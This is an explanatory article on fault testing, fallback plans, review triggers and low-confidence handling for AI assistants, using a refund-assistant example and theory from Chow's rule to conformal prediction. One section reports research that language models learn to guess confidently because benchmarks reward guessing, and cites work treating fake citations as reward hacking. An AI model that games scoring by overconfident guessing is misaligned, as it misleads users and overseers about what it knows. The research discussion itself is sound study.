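# Testing AI assistants under fault conditions: fallback plans, renewed review after changes, and low-confidence outputs

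## What developers are asked to do, and the terms needed

An AI assistant is software built around a large language model, a program trained on text that writes its answers a few letters or a word at a time. Companies connect these models to their own documents and software so that the assistant can also look up a contract or make a payment. Any of these connections can break, and the model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Regulators and expert bodies therefore ask developers to prepare for faults and test how the assistant behaves when they occur. They also ask developers to keep a tested fallback, which is something the system does instead when its normal method is unavailable or no longer trustworthy. Finally, they ask developers to decide in advance which changes require a new safety review, and to have a procedure for outputs in which the system has low confidence.

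### The European assessment list

All four requests appear in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a questionnaire for developers and buyers of AI systems. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission set up in 2018, published it in July 2020. Its questions are grouped under seven headings, from human oversight to accountability, and the four requests are all under the heading of technical robustness and safety.

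The group asks developers whether they planned for fault tolerance, for instance with a duplicate system or a parallel one, which may be AI or conventional software. Its glossary defines fault tolerance as the ability to keep operating properly when some components fail, with any loss of quality in proportion to the severity of the failure. The group also asks whether developers have a mechanism to evaluate when a changed system merits "a new review of its technical robustness and safety". It asks for "tested failsafe fallback plans to address AI system errors of whatever origin", with governance procedures to trigger them, and for a proper procedure for handling results with a low confidence score. A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely an output is to be correct.

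The fallback question is the most demanding of the four. "Failsafe" means a failure leads to a harmless state, often because the system stops. "Of whatever origin" covers both a supplier's outage and the developer's own mistake, and "tested" rules out a plan that has been written but never tried. This question partly conflicts with the one about fault tolerance, because a fault-tolerant system keeps running while a failsafe one often stops. A developer who wants to answer yes to both must decide which response suits each fault.

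The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not specify how large a change merits a review, what counts as a low confidence score, or how much testing a fallback plan needs to count as tested. The group reports on the list's website that it revised the draft after a pilot phase and used fewer adjectives open to interpretation, but the revised list still contains "proper" and "low".

ALTAI is voluntary, and the group that wrote it expressly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. The group finished it more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has questions about training data and about systems that keep learning in use, but none about tool calls (requests by the assistant to outside software) or about a supplier replacing the model with a newer one.

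The list's age matters most for companies that buy their AI. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud tried the list on a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought ready-made. Three researchers and the company each filled it in separately. Their scores for transparency ranged from zero to about 4, but they agreed more closely on technical robustness and safety, which tended to score low. The company's own senior staff could not answer several questions about the internal workings of a component they had not built, and the researchers had to guess because the online tool has no "don't know" option. This is one case, and Tokas and colleagues claim only that the exercise helps people discuss a system. Still, anyone who builds an assistant on another company's model is in much the same position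 as the marketplace, so yes answers to the four questions are weak evidence that the assistant will cope.

### The legal counterpart

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on high-risk ones, such as software that scores exams, sifts job applications or rates borrowers. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) summarises it, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for developers. It paraphrases Article 15(4) as saying that robustness can be achieved through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

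The same "may" appears in the AI Act's *Recital 75*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles. Under it, developers should take technical and organisational measures, which may include a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves boundaries set in advance. So developers have a duty to make the system resilient, and a backup or fail-safe plan is one way the Act names to do that. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) reads the requirements as mandating fallback mechanisms, which fits the recital less well. Its checklist includes a check that the system can hand control to a person after a failure, but it cites the expert group's guidelines for that check, not the Act.

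It is still unclear how much resilience is enough. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that such a general rule needs detailed standards alongside it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By the timeline's October 2026 update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready,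 so companies should not count on another extension.

Most general assistants fall outside these requirements. The European Commission classes the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU as minimal or no risk, and its rules for chatbots mainly concern transparency, meaning that people should know they are dealing with a machine. That disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. However, DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that a provider who markets a general-purpose system for recruitment or public-sector decisions may not escape the high-risk class with a carve-out in the terms of service.

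### An example: the refund assistant

Suppose an electricity company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and issues refunds of up to 200 euros without staff approval. The company rents the model from an AI provider and built the rest itself.

This assistant is probably not high-risk. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, lists customer service chatbots among applications that present no particular risk. The company's line of business does not by itself change that. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI in the supply of electricity is high-risk if the provider intends it as a "safety component", and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the way into that class as a narrow gateway. This assistant pays refunds and does not control the grid. It could be high-risk if the company also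 let it judge customers' creditworthiness before offering them instalments. As things stand, the company must disclose that customers are talking to a machine, but the four duties are voluntary under the AI Act.

Six parts of the assistant can go wrong. A fault is a defect or disturbance in one of these parts or in its surroundings. Some faults raise an error message, which other software can catch. A fault that raises no error message is called a silent fault.

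| Part | What it does | Fault with an error message | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the conversation, writes replies and tool calls | The conversation exceeds the length the model accepts | A new version stops asking for a meter reading before a refund |
| System prompt | Gives the model the company's standing instructions | The file with the instructions fails to load | An edit deletes the sentence about the 200-euro limit |
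| Retrieval | Finds tariff sheets and contract terms for the model to read | The search index is unreachable | The search returns last year's tariff sheet |
| Tools | Look up accounts and pay refunds | The billing system times out | The lookup returns a tidy record for the wrong customer |
| Safety filters | Block forbidden or harmful messages | The filter service crashes | The filter blocks a customer who reports an electric shock |
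| Hosting | Runs the other parts, often on another firm's servers | The servers go down | Some requests reach an outdated copy of the model |

A failure is the visible result of an uncontained fault, when the assistant does not do what it should. If the lookup returns the wrong customer's record, the company's software can prevent a failure by comparing the account number in the record with the one the customer gave. Without that check, the assistant calculates a refund from another customer's bills and pays it. Because the reply is polite, the payment goes through, and every technical log looks normal, the company may not learn of the fault until an auditor or an angry customer reports it weeks later, or may never learn of it.

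The distinction matters for fallback design because software that retries a request or switches to a backup usually waits for an error message or a missed deadline. A silent fault produces neither, so a working fallback may sit unused while the assistant keeps making mistakes. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), which describes an AI system for disaster response, includes both kinds in its programme of deliberate faults: delayed or timed-out connections, as well as late or missing data and unnoticed drift in the model or prompt version. For each fault, the designers record how often safety limits trip, how often the case goes to a person and whether the system can return to the earlier version.

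### The four duties in this example

*Testing for faults.* A customer is owed 150 euros. The assistant sends the payment request and the bank transfers the money, but the confirmation gets lost. To the assistant, the payment appears to have failed. If it tries again, the customer receives 300 euros, and the 200-euro limit does not prevent this because each payment is below it. An engineer can check for this before launch by making the payment tool time out *after* it has paid and counting the transfers. ALTAI's question about fault tolerance covers only planning, but a plan for this case is hard to trust until somebody has tested it.

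Developers are asked to keep a fallback. Suppose the model provider's servers go down on the evening of a storm. The company could switch to a second provider's model, put up a page with fixed information, or send everyone to the telephone line. For refunds, stopping is failsafe, because a customer who waits a day for 40 euros suffers little. For someone reporting a fallen power line, a stopped assistant is itself a danger, so that request needs a route that works without the model. The company also has to decide who or what triggers the switch, and whether the replacement model may pay refunds if nobody has tested it with the payment tool.

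*Reviewing after changes.* When the provider replaces its model with a newer version, the assistant may start granting refunds that it used to refer to staff, even though the company has edited nothing. This is a regression, meaning that something that worked before an update no longer works after it. The company needs review triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that require a new technical and safety review. Obvious candidates are a new model version, a new tool, and a rise in the refund limit from 200 to 500 euros. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt probably should not trigger a review, though the deleted sentence in the table above was also a small edit. The law has a separate test for whether a high-risk system has changed substantially.

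*Handling low confidence.* For example, a customer asks for a refund after a tariff change, and the assistant retrieves two contradictory documents. It might ask for the date of the contract, decline to answer (abstention), or hand the request to a person (escalation). The company has to decide which of these happens at what level of confidence, and for that it needs a confidence score. An ordinary chat reply does not come with one, and a sentence such as "I am quite sure" is not a measurement, so the developer has to compute the score in some other way and then test whether it is reliable.

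### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Developers can use the mathematics of fallbacks and abstention to work out what follows from given assumptions, such as that two systems fail independently. Outage records are a better way to check whether two real model providers do fail independently. They give the frequency and length of interruptions, but they mostly cover faults that somebody noticed. A tool that returns the wrong customer's record, for example, will not appear on a provider's status page.

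Fault injection is a controlled experiment in which researchers cause a fault on purpose and observe how the system responds. This lets them attribute the result to the fault and study silent faults as easily as obvious ones. It does not show how often such faults occur in service, and because model makers replace their products within months, a measured failure rate soon becomes outdated even where the underlying weakness persists. Incident reports describe chains of events that affected real customers and that nobody had thought to simulate. But companies choose what to publish, and readers cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many days passed without an incident.

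Laws and company policies establish what a developer is required to do or has promised to do. They are not evidence that the developer did it, or that doing it would have prevented harm. Many fallback plans end with "a person takes over", so studies of people in that situation matter more than their number might suggest. A handover that works in the plan may reach an employee who has no time to read the conversation, or who has not handled a refund by hand for a year.

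## The theory of low confidence: when to answer, ask or refer

The refund assistant has calculated a refund of 40 euros for a customer, but her contract changed in spring and the assistant may have used the wrong tariff. It can give this answer or refer the request to an employee. The better choice depends on the probability that the answer is correct (p), the cost of a wrong answer (E) and the cost of a referral (R).

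A correct answer costs nothing and a wrong one costs E, so answering costs (1 − p) × E on average. A referral costs R either way. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × E < R, which rearranges to:

**p > 1 − R/E**

This is Chow's rule. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost model and its solution. Chow had already weighted errors, rejections and correct readings in a 1957 paper on character recognition.

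Suppose a wrong statement about a refund costs the company 20 euros in complaints and corrections, and a referral costs 2 euros of an employee's time. The threshold for answering is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If the answer has a 0.95 probability of being correct, giving it costs 1 euro on average, less than a referral. At 0.8 it costs 4 euros, so the request should go to an employee.

Now suppose the assistant is about to transfer 180 euros to a bank account that the customer typed into the chat, and the company cannot recover money sent to the wrong person. Adding the same 20 euros for handling the complaint makes E 200 and raises the threshold to 0.99. Going ahead at 0.95 confidence now loses 10 euros on average. The assistant may therefore be confident enough to tell the customer what she is owed but not confident enough to pay her.

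The referral cost can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule for this case. If a long queue on the night of a storm raises the cost of a referral to 5 euros, the threshold for a statement about a refund falls to 0.75. If a referral costs at least as much as an error, the assistant should always answer.

### Calibration and ranking

To apply the rule, the company needs a value for p, but it has only a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% chance of rain.

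Coverage is the share of requests that the assistant answers itself. When the company lowers the threshold, coverage rises, and the share of wrong answers usually rises with it. A risk-coverage curve plots these two shares against each other. The table lists ten invented answers, sorted by score, and its last two columns contain the points of the curve.

| Answer | Score | Correct? | Coverage if the assistant answers down to this row | Wrong among those answered |
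|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.93 | Yes | 40% | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 0.91 | No | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6 | 0.85 | Yes | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 7 | 0.80 | Yes | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 8 | 0.75 | No | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 9 | 0.65 | Yes | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 10 | 0.60 | No | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The scores average 0.84, but only seven of the ten answers are correct, so the assistant is overconfident. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers five requests and gets one wrong. The error costs 20 euros and the five referrals cost 10, for a total of 30 euros. Referring all ten requests would have cost 20 euros. The company used the right formula but lost money because the scores were badly calibrated. A threshold of 0.92 would have cost only 12 euros, but ten answers are too few to set a threshold.

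The same scores rank the answers fairly well, since most of the errors are near the bottom. Squaring every score would change the calibration but not the order of the answers or the risk-coverage curve. Conversely, a score of 0.7 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated here, because seven out of ten are correct, but useless for choosing which requests to refer.

Franc and colleagues show which property of the scores a developer needs for each purpose. If employees can take 30% of requests, the company refers the 30% with the lowest scores, and a good ranking is enough. The same is true if the company wants to answer as many requests as possible while keeping errors below 5%, for example, although it needs checked past answers to find the cut-off. Franc and colleagues don't recommend either approach over the cost rule, but they note that the referral cost can be hard to state when it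 and the cost of errors are in different units. Referrals might be measured in minutes of staff time, for instance, and errors in lost trust.

The cost rule with a threshold calculated from E and R requires calibrated probabilities, but mainly near the threshold, because the decision depends only on which side a probability falls. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Near the threshold, however, even a small error can lead to the wrong decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proves that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*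 (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice.

A developer can often repair calibration. If checked answers with scores around 0.9 were correct only 80% of the time, the software can treat 0.9 as 0.8 from then on. This correction usually does not change how the answers rank against each other, so if the score often ranks wrong answers above correct ones, the developer needs a better signal.

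### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get a guaranteed error rate from a score that may be badly calibrated. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Suppose the assistant has to decide which of four tariffs applied to a customer, and it gives each tariff a score between 0 and 1. The company has 99 past requests for which an employee has established the correct tariff, and it will accept an error rate of 10%. It then proceeds as follows:

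1. For each past request, subtract the score of the *correct* tariff from 1. The result is small when the assistant favoured the correct tariff and large when it did not.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. (The position is the number of past requests plus one, times 0.9, rounded up.) Say this value is 0.7.
3. For a new request, keep every tariff for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.7. These are the tariffs with a score of at least 0.3.
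4. If one tariff remains, answer. If several remain, or none, ask the customer or refer the request.

The set from step 3 contains the correct tariff with a probability of at least 90%. If the new request is of the same sort as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee does not require a calibrated score, but a poor score leads to larger sets and more referrals.

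The argument depends on the new request being like the old ones. Technically, the examples must be exchangeable, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains as every ordering of them being equally probable. If the company introduces a new tariff in January that the assistant handles badly, the new results will tend to rank near the top of the list, and the sets will miss the correct tariff more than 10% of the time. A new model version can have the same effect because it changes the scores, so the company should collect new calibration data after an update. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) covers variants for some kinds of distribution shift, but a developer has to know something about the shift to use them.

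Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all requests. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and the sets contain the correct tariff for 95% of them, while the other 10% are about storm damage and the sets contain the correct tariff for only 45% of those. The overall rate is exactly 90%, but the sets miss the correct tariff in more than half of the storm damage requests. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that no method can guarantee the same rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data, except by returning every possible answer.

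Developers could also misread the 10%. It limits how often the set misses the correct tariff across all requests, including those where the set contains several tariffs and the assistant doesn't answer. If 50 of 100 requests lead to a single tariff and all ten misses are among them, 20% of the answers customers receive are wrong. A company that wants to limit the share of wrong answers has to choose its threshold for that purpose. Franc and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that chooses such a threshold from a limited sample.

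### When the employee can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns every referral a fixed loss, R, which assumes that the employee always finds the correct answer. Learning-to-defer methods drop this assumption. If h is the probability that the employee gets the request wrong and E is the loss from a wrong answer, a referral has an expected loss of R + h × E. The assistant should therefore answer when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is greater than 1 − h − R/E.

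Under Chow's rule with E = 20 and R = 2, an assistant that has a 0.85 probability of being correct should refer the request. If employees get 8% of such requests wrong (h = 0.08), the threshold falls to 0.82 and the assistant should answer. For an old tariff that employees no longer remember, h might be 0.3 and the threshold 0.6. If the employee's time costs nothing, the rule reduces to the one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), which is to hand over only if the model's expected error is higher than the expert's.

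The comparison involves two error rates, so the company must either calibrate both or have the software learn the decision directly from examples. Either way, it needs to know where its employees make mistakes, which few companies record. A company that checks only the requests that reached an employee can't tell how well employees would have handled the rest. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the work by selecting informative requests for the human to answer, then training the model and the handover rule together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts with different costs, who can be people or other models. The refund assistant could then choose between a trainee, a billing specialist and a more expensive model.

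The analysis so far treats h as a stable property of the request. In practice, h also depends on how busy the employee is and how much of the conversation they have read, so a handover rule trained in a quiet month may send too many requests to people during a busy one.

### What is different about generated text

Most of this theory was built for systems that choose from a list, such as digit readers. An assistant writes sentences, so it can word the same answer in many ways. The model divides its probability between "You will get 40 euros back", "Your refund comes to €40" and hundreds of other wordings. The probability of any one sentence can therefore be tiny even when the model gives almost no probability to any other amount. A useful confidence score has to group answers by meaning. One way is to generate several answers and check whether they agree.

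Kalai and colleagues suggest testing the model's behaviour, which does not require knowing the probability of any particular sentence. The tester states different confidence thresholds in the prompt and compares how often the model is right and wrong at each one.

Long answers can be partly wrong. If a letter about a bill contains ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole letter is correct is only about 74%. Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. A score for each claim is more useful for the refund assistant, which can then leave out the doubtful claim about next year's prices and send the rest.

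In multi-step tasks, the risk of error grows with each step. To pay a refund, the assistant identifies the customer, finds the contract, calculates the amount and sends the payment. If each step has a 0.97 probability of being correct given that the earlier ones were, every step clears the 0.9 threshold, but the whole task, at about 0.89, does not. If the company knows only that each step has an overall success rate of 97%, and not how the errors are related, the probability for the whole task could be anywhere between 0.88 and 0.97. The company should therefore apply the threshold to the whole task just before the payment, because everything up to that point can still be undone. A check along the way, such as comparing account numbers, can raise the probability again.

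### Do tests teach models to guess?

The theory gives a model no reason to abstain if its developers reward guesses, and Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that developers do. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than an abstention. For example, a model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance on each of the others. If it guesses on those, it scores about 68 and gives about 32 wrong answers. If it abstains, it gives no wrong answers but scores 60 and ranks lower on the leaderboard.

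"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to abstain, but tests that reward guessing work against this. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit.

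Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give 0 for an abstention. The deduction is 9 points for t = 0.9 and 3 points for t = 0.75 (the preprint mistakenly gives 2). This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t) points, so R/E is 1 − t and the model should answer only when its confidence is above t.

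*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with points deducted for wrong answers. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring the safeguard looked harmful, because GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. But with one point deducted per error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, because it answered only 14% of the questions wrongly, down from 44%. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard they were still so overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9 points that they would have scored better by never answering.

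Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation entirely. They argue that a language model continues patterns of text and has no internal state that corresponds to knowing or not knowing, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. They recommend an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces an abstention if the claim fails, and they report that this prevented all false answers in their experiments. That is good evidence for outside checks where a database exists, but weak evidence that models have no usable internal signal. In the *Nature* experiment, the same model produced and compared the answers without an outside source of truth, and the comparison removed far more wrong answers than correct ones.

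A narrower objection, and one harder to dismiss, is that models might learn to abstain without learning when to do so. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but they fell by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better, as the *Nature* results suggest, but a company should not assume that writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" in the system prompt implements Chow's rule.

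Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using a recalibrated score for whether the model judged its own answer to be correct, so raising the threshold can never produce more answers. When the calibration data came from the same questions, this worked clearly better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. It did worse at 0.75 when the calibration data came from a different question set, so the company would need to calibrate on its own customers' requests.

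Changing the tests would probably not be enough to stop models from guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that training based on human ratings also encourages guessing, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment, so it is unclear how much a change in grading would help. The *Nature* article concedes that real users rarely state a threshold. A customer who asks about her bill will not mention how much harm a wrong answer would do her, so the company has to work that out.

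### Choosing a response

The same principle applies to options besides answering and referring. The best choice is the response with the lowest estimated average loss, including losses from what is likely to happen next.

In the earlier example, a customer's refund depends on two contradictory documents. The assistant gives each a 50% chance of being the right one, so answering costs 10 euros on average, while referring her costs 2. The assistant could also ask for the date of her contract, at an assumed cost of 0.30 euros in annoyance. Nine times out of ten she knows the date, and the assistant can then answer with a 98% chance of being right, at an average cost of 0.40 euros. Otherwise it refers her. Asking therefore costs an average of 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.86 euros, less than half the cost of referring her straight away.

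Another search of the company's records might cost only 0.05 euros and resolve the doubt three times out of ten. If the assistant searches first and asks only when the search fails, the average cost falls to about 0.77 euros. But searching is pointless if the assistant is unsure what the customer means.

| Response | When the cost rule favours it | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The customer probably knows the missing fact and can supply it easily | Asks for the date of the contract |
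| Further retrieval | The missing fact is probably in the records | Looks for the tariff sheet valid on that date |
| Hedged answer | The customer can check before acting, so an error costs less | Gives an estimate and says the next bill will confirm it |
| Abstention | A wrong answer is worse than none, and an employee would know no better | Declines to predict next year's prices |
| Escalation | An employee is more likely to be right, by enough to justify the time | Passes on a disputed meter reading |
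| Refusal to act | The action is hard to undo and the probability is below its higher threshold | Explains the refund but does not pay it yet |

A hedge is useful only if it changes what the customer does. If "this is an estimate" leads her to wait for the bill, the cost of an error might fall from 20 euros to 8, and the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. If she spends the money anyway, the threshold should stay at 0.9. Hedging does not work for payments, because the assistant either sends the 180 euros or does not.

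Answering is sometimes more cautious than declining. For the customer who reports a fallen power line, an unnecessary warning does very little harm, so the rule favours immediately sending a fixed message with the emergency number and advice to keep away, even if the assistant is unsure what she has seen. The assistant can alert an employee at the same time.

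## The theory of fallback plans: what a backup can and cannot add

The fixed warning about a fallen power line is a simple fallback that can reach the customer even when the model is down. Other fallbacks range from resending the same request to switching the assistant off. Each deals with some faults and adds a new risk, so a company usually combines several.

### The forms of fallback

Retrying helps with brief faults, such as a dropped connection. If one account lookup in 50 fails by chance, two in a row fail only once in 2,500 times. A lookup is safe to repeat, but repeating a payment whose confirmation got lost pays the customer twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a reference number that the company's software sends with the payment. If a second request has the same number, the bank's system returns the first result and transfers no more money. The company should tie the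 number to the refund case, because if its software creates a new number for every tool call, the bank's system treats a retry by the model as a separate payment.

Retries can also turn a short overload into a long outage. Suppose the model attempts a lookup up to three times, the company's software tries each attempt up to three times, and the network software sends each of those tries up to three times. One customer question can then lead to 27 requests to a billing system that is already overloaded. Engineers therefore allow retries in only one layer, lengthen the wait after each attempt, and add a random delay so that thousands of assistants don't all retry in the same second.

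After a set number of failures, a circuit breaker rejects new requests immediately. After a minute or so, it lets a test request through and resumes normal service if that succeeds. This gives an overloaded service time to recover and spares customers a long wait. But if the breaker trips too easily, it cuts off a service that still worked for most people. It also needs a backup to switch to.

The backup could be a second provider's model, which covers an outage at the first provider. But the company wrote and tested its system prompt for the first model, and the substitute may apply the 200-euro limit less strictly or give in more easily to a customer who claims to be a manager. If the first provider ran safety filters on its own servers, an outage there disables them too. A smaller model helps when the main one is slow or overloaded, but it has the same drawbacks and usually makes more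 mistakes. With either substitute, the company needs to repeat its safety tests and recalibrate its confidence scores.

Fixed rules and stored answers work without any model, so they cannot invent a tariff. However, they can quote an outdated one, and they cannot help customers whose questions are not on the list. In read-only mode, the assistant still looks up accounts and answers questions but cannot make payments. This helps when the payment tool is faulty, but if the lookups are faulty, customers continue to receive wrong information.

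Escalation to employees suits faults that affect a few unusual requests. It can't cover a complete outage. If 600 customers an hour write in during a storm and five employees can each handle ten an hour, the queue grows by 550 an hour. Stopping the assistant entirely is the last resort, for faults that nobody yet understands.

### When stopping is safe

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two control systems in which a pair of programs checked each other. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as a train can, so disconnecting the system was acceptable only because backup procedures allowed the crew to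 fly on and land safely.

The company can likewise ask, for each function of its assistant, whether the customer can wait. Emergency reports can't wait, and neither can a request from a customer who must arrange instalments by this evening to avoid being cut off. For such requests, the assistant has to continue at reduced quality or hand over to something that works.

Stopping halfway through a payment is also dangerous. If the assistant shuts down after the bank has transferred a refund but before the billing system has recorded it, an employee may pay it again. To stop safely, the software has to refuse new payments, finish those under way and list any whose outcome is unknown.

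A company that counts only wrong answers will also overrate a system that often stops. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that if giving no result were acceptable, any program could be made as reliable as desired by having it abort every time. The company should count stops and referrals as well as errors.

### How much availability a second service adds

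Suppose each of two model providers is available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for a share u = 0.005. A share b of that downtime has a cause that hits both, and the switch to the backup works with probability s. The assistant then has no working model for roughly this share of the time:

**b × u + ((1 − b) × u)² + (1 − s) × (1 − b) × u**

The first term is the shared downtime, the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap, and the third covers times when the backup was ready but the switch failed.

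| Assumptions | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers, perfect switch | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| A tenth of the downtime is shared | about 99.95% | 4.6 hours |
| In addition, the switch works only 95% of the time | about 99.93% | 6.5 hours |

Even in the last row, the second provider saves more than 37 hours a year, so it may well be worth the money. But the remaining downtime is 30 times as long as calculated for independent providers. A third provider exposed to the same shared causes would save only about ten minutes more. Raising the reliability of the switch from 95% to 99% would save an hour and a half, and halving the shared downtime would save two hours.

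A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables both the main system and its backup. Both models might run in the same data centre or depend on the same login service. Both certainly depend on the company's billing system, and they share any fault in the system prompt if the company copies it from one to the other. An outage can also spread when the first provider's customers all move to the second and overload it. Developers can find many of these causes by listing everything each system needs and checking for items that appear on both lists.

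Companies often guess how reliable the switch to a backup is. A switch that works 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence of reliability. The company would need 59 successes in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the switch works at least 95% of the time. Those trials would also have to resemble a real outage, when traffic is heavy and other services may be failing.

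The calculation also leaves out silent faults, since it counts a service as available whenever it responds.

### Programs and models that fail together

A company could try to catch wrong answers by running several systems and comparing their results. Engineers have long tried this with ordinary software in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the majority result is used.

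Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

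Voting can still reduce failures despite this result. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. They also explain that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a company can't establish independence by checking that two systems contain different bugs.

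In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, these programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same fault, a wrong formula for the smallest circle around three points, which appeared in different programming languages and in AI tools from different companies. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it.

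*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model.

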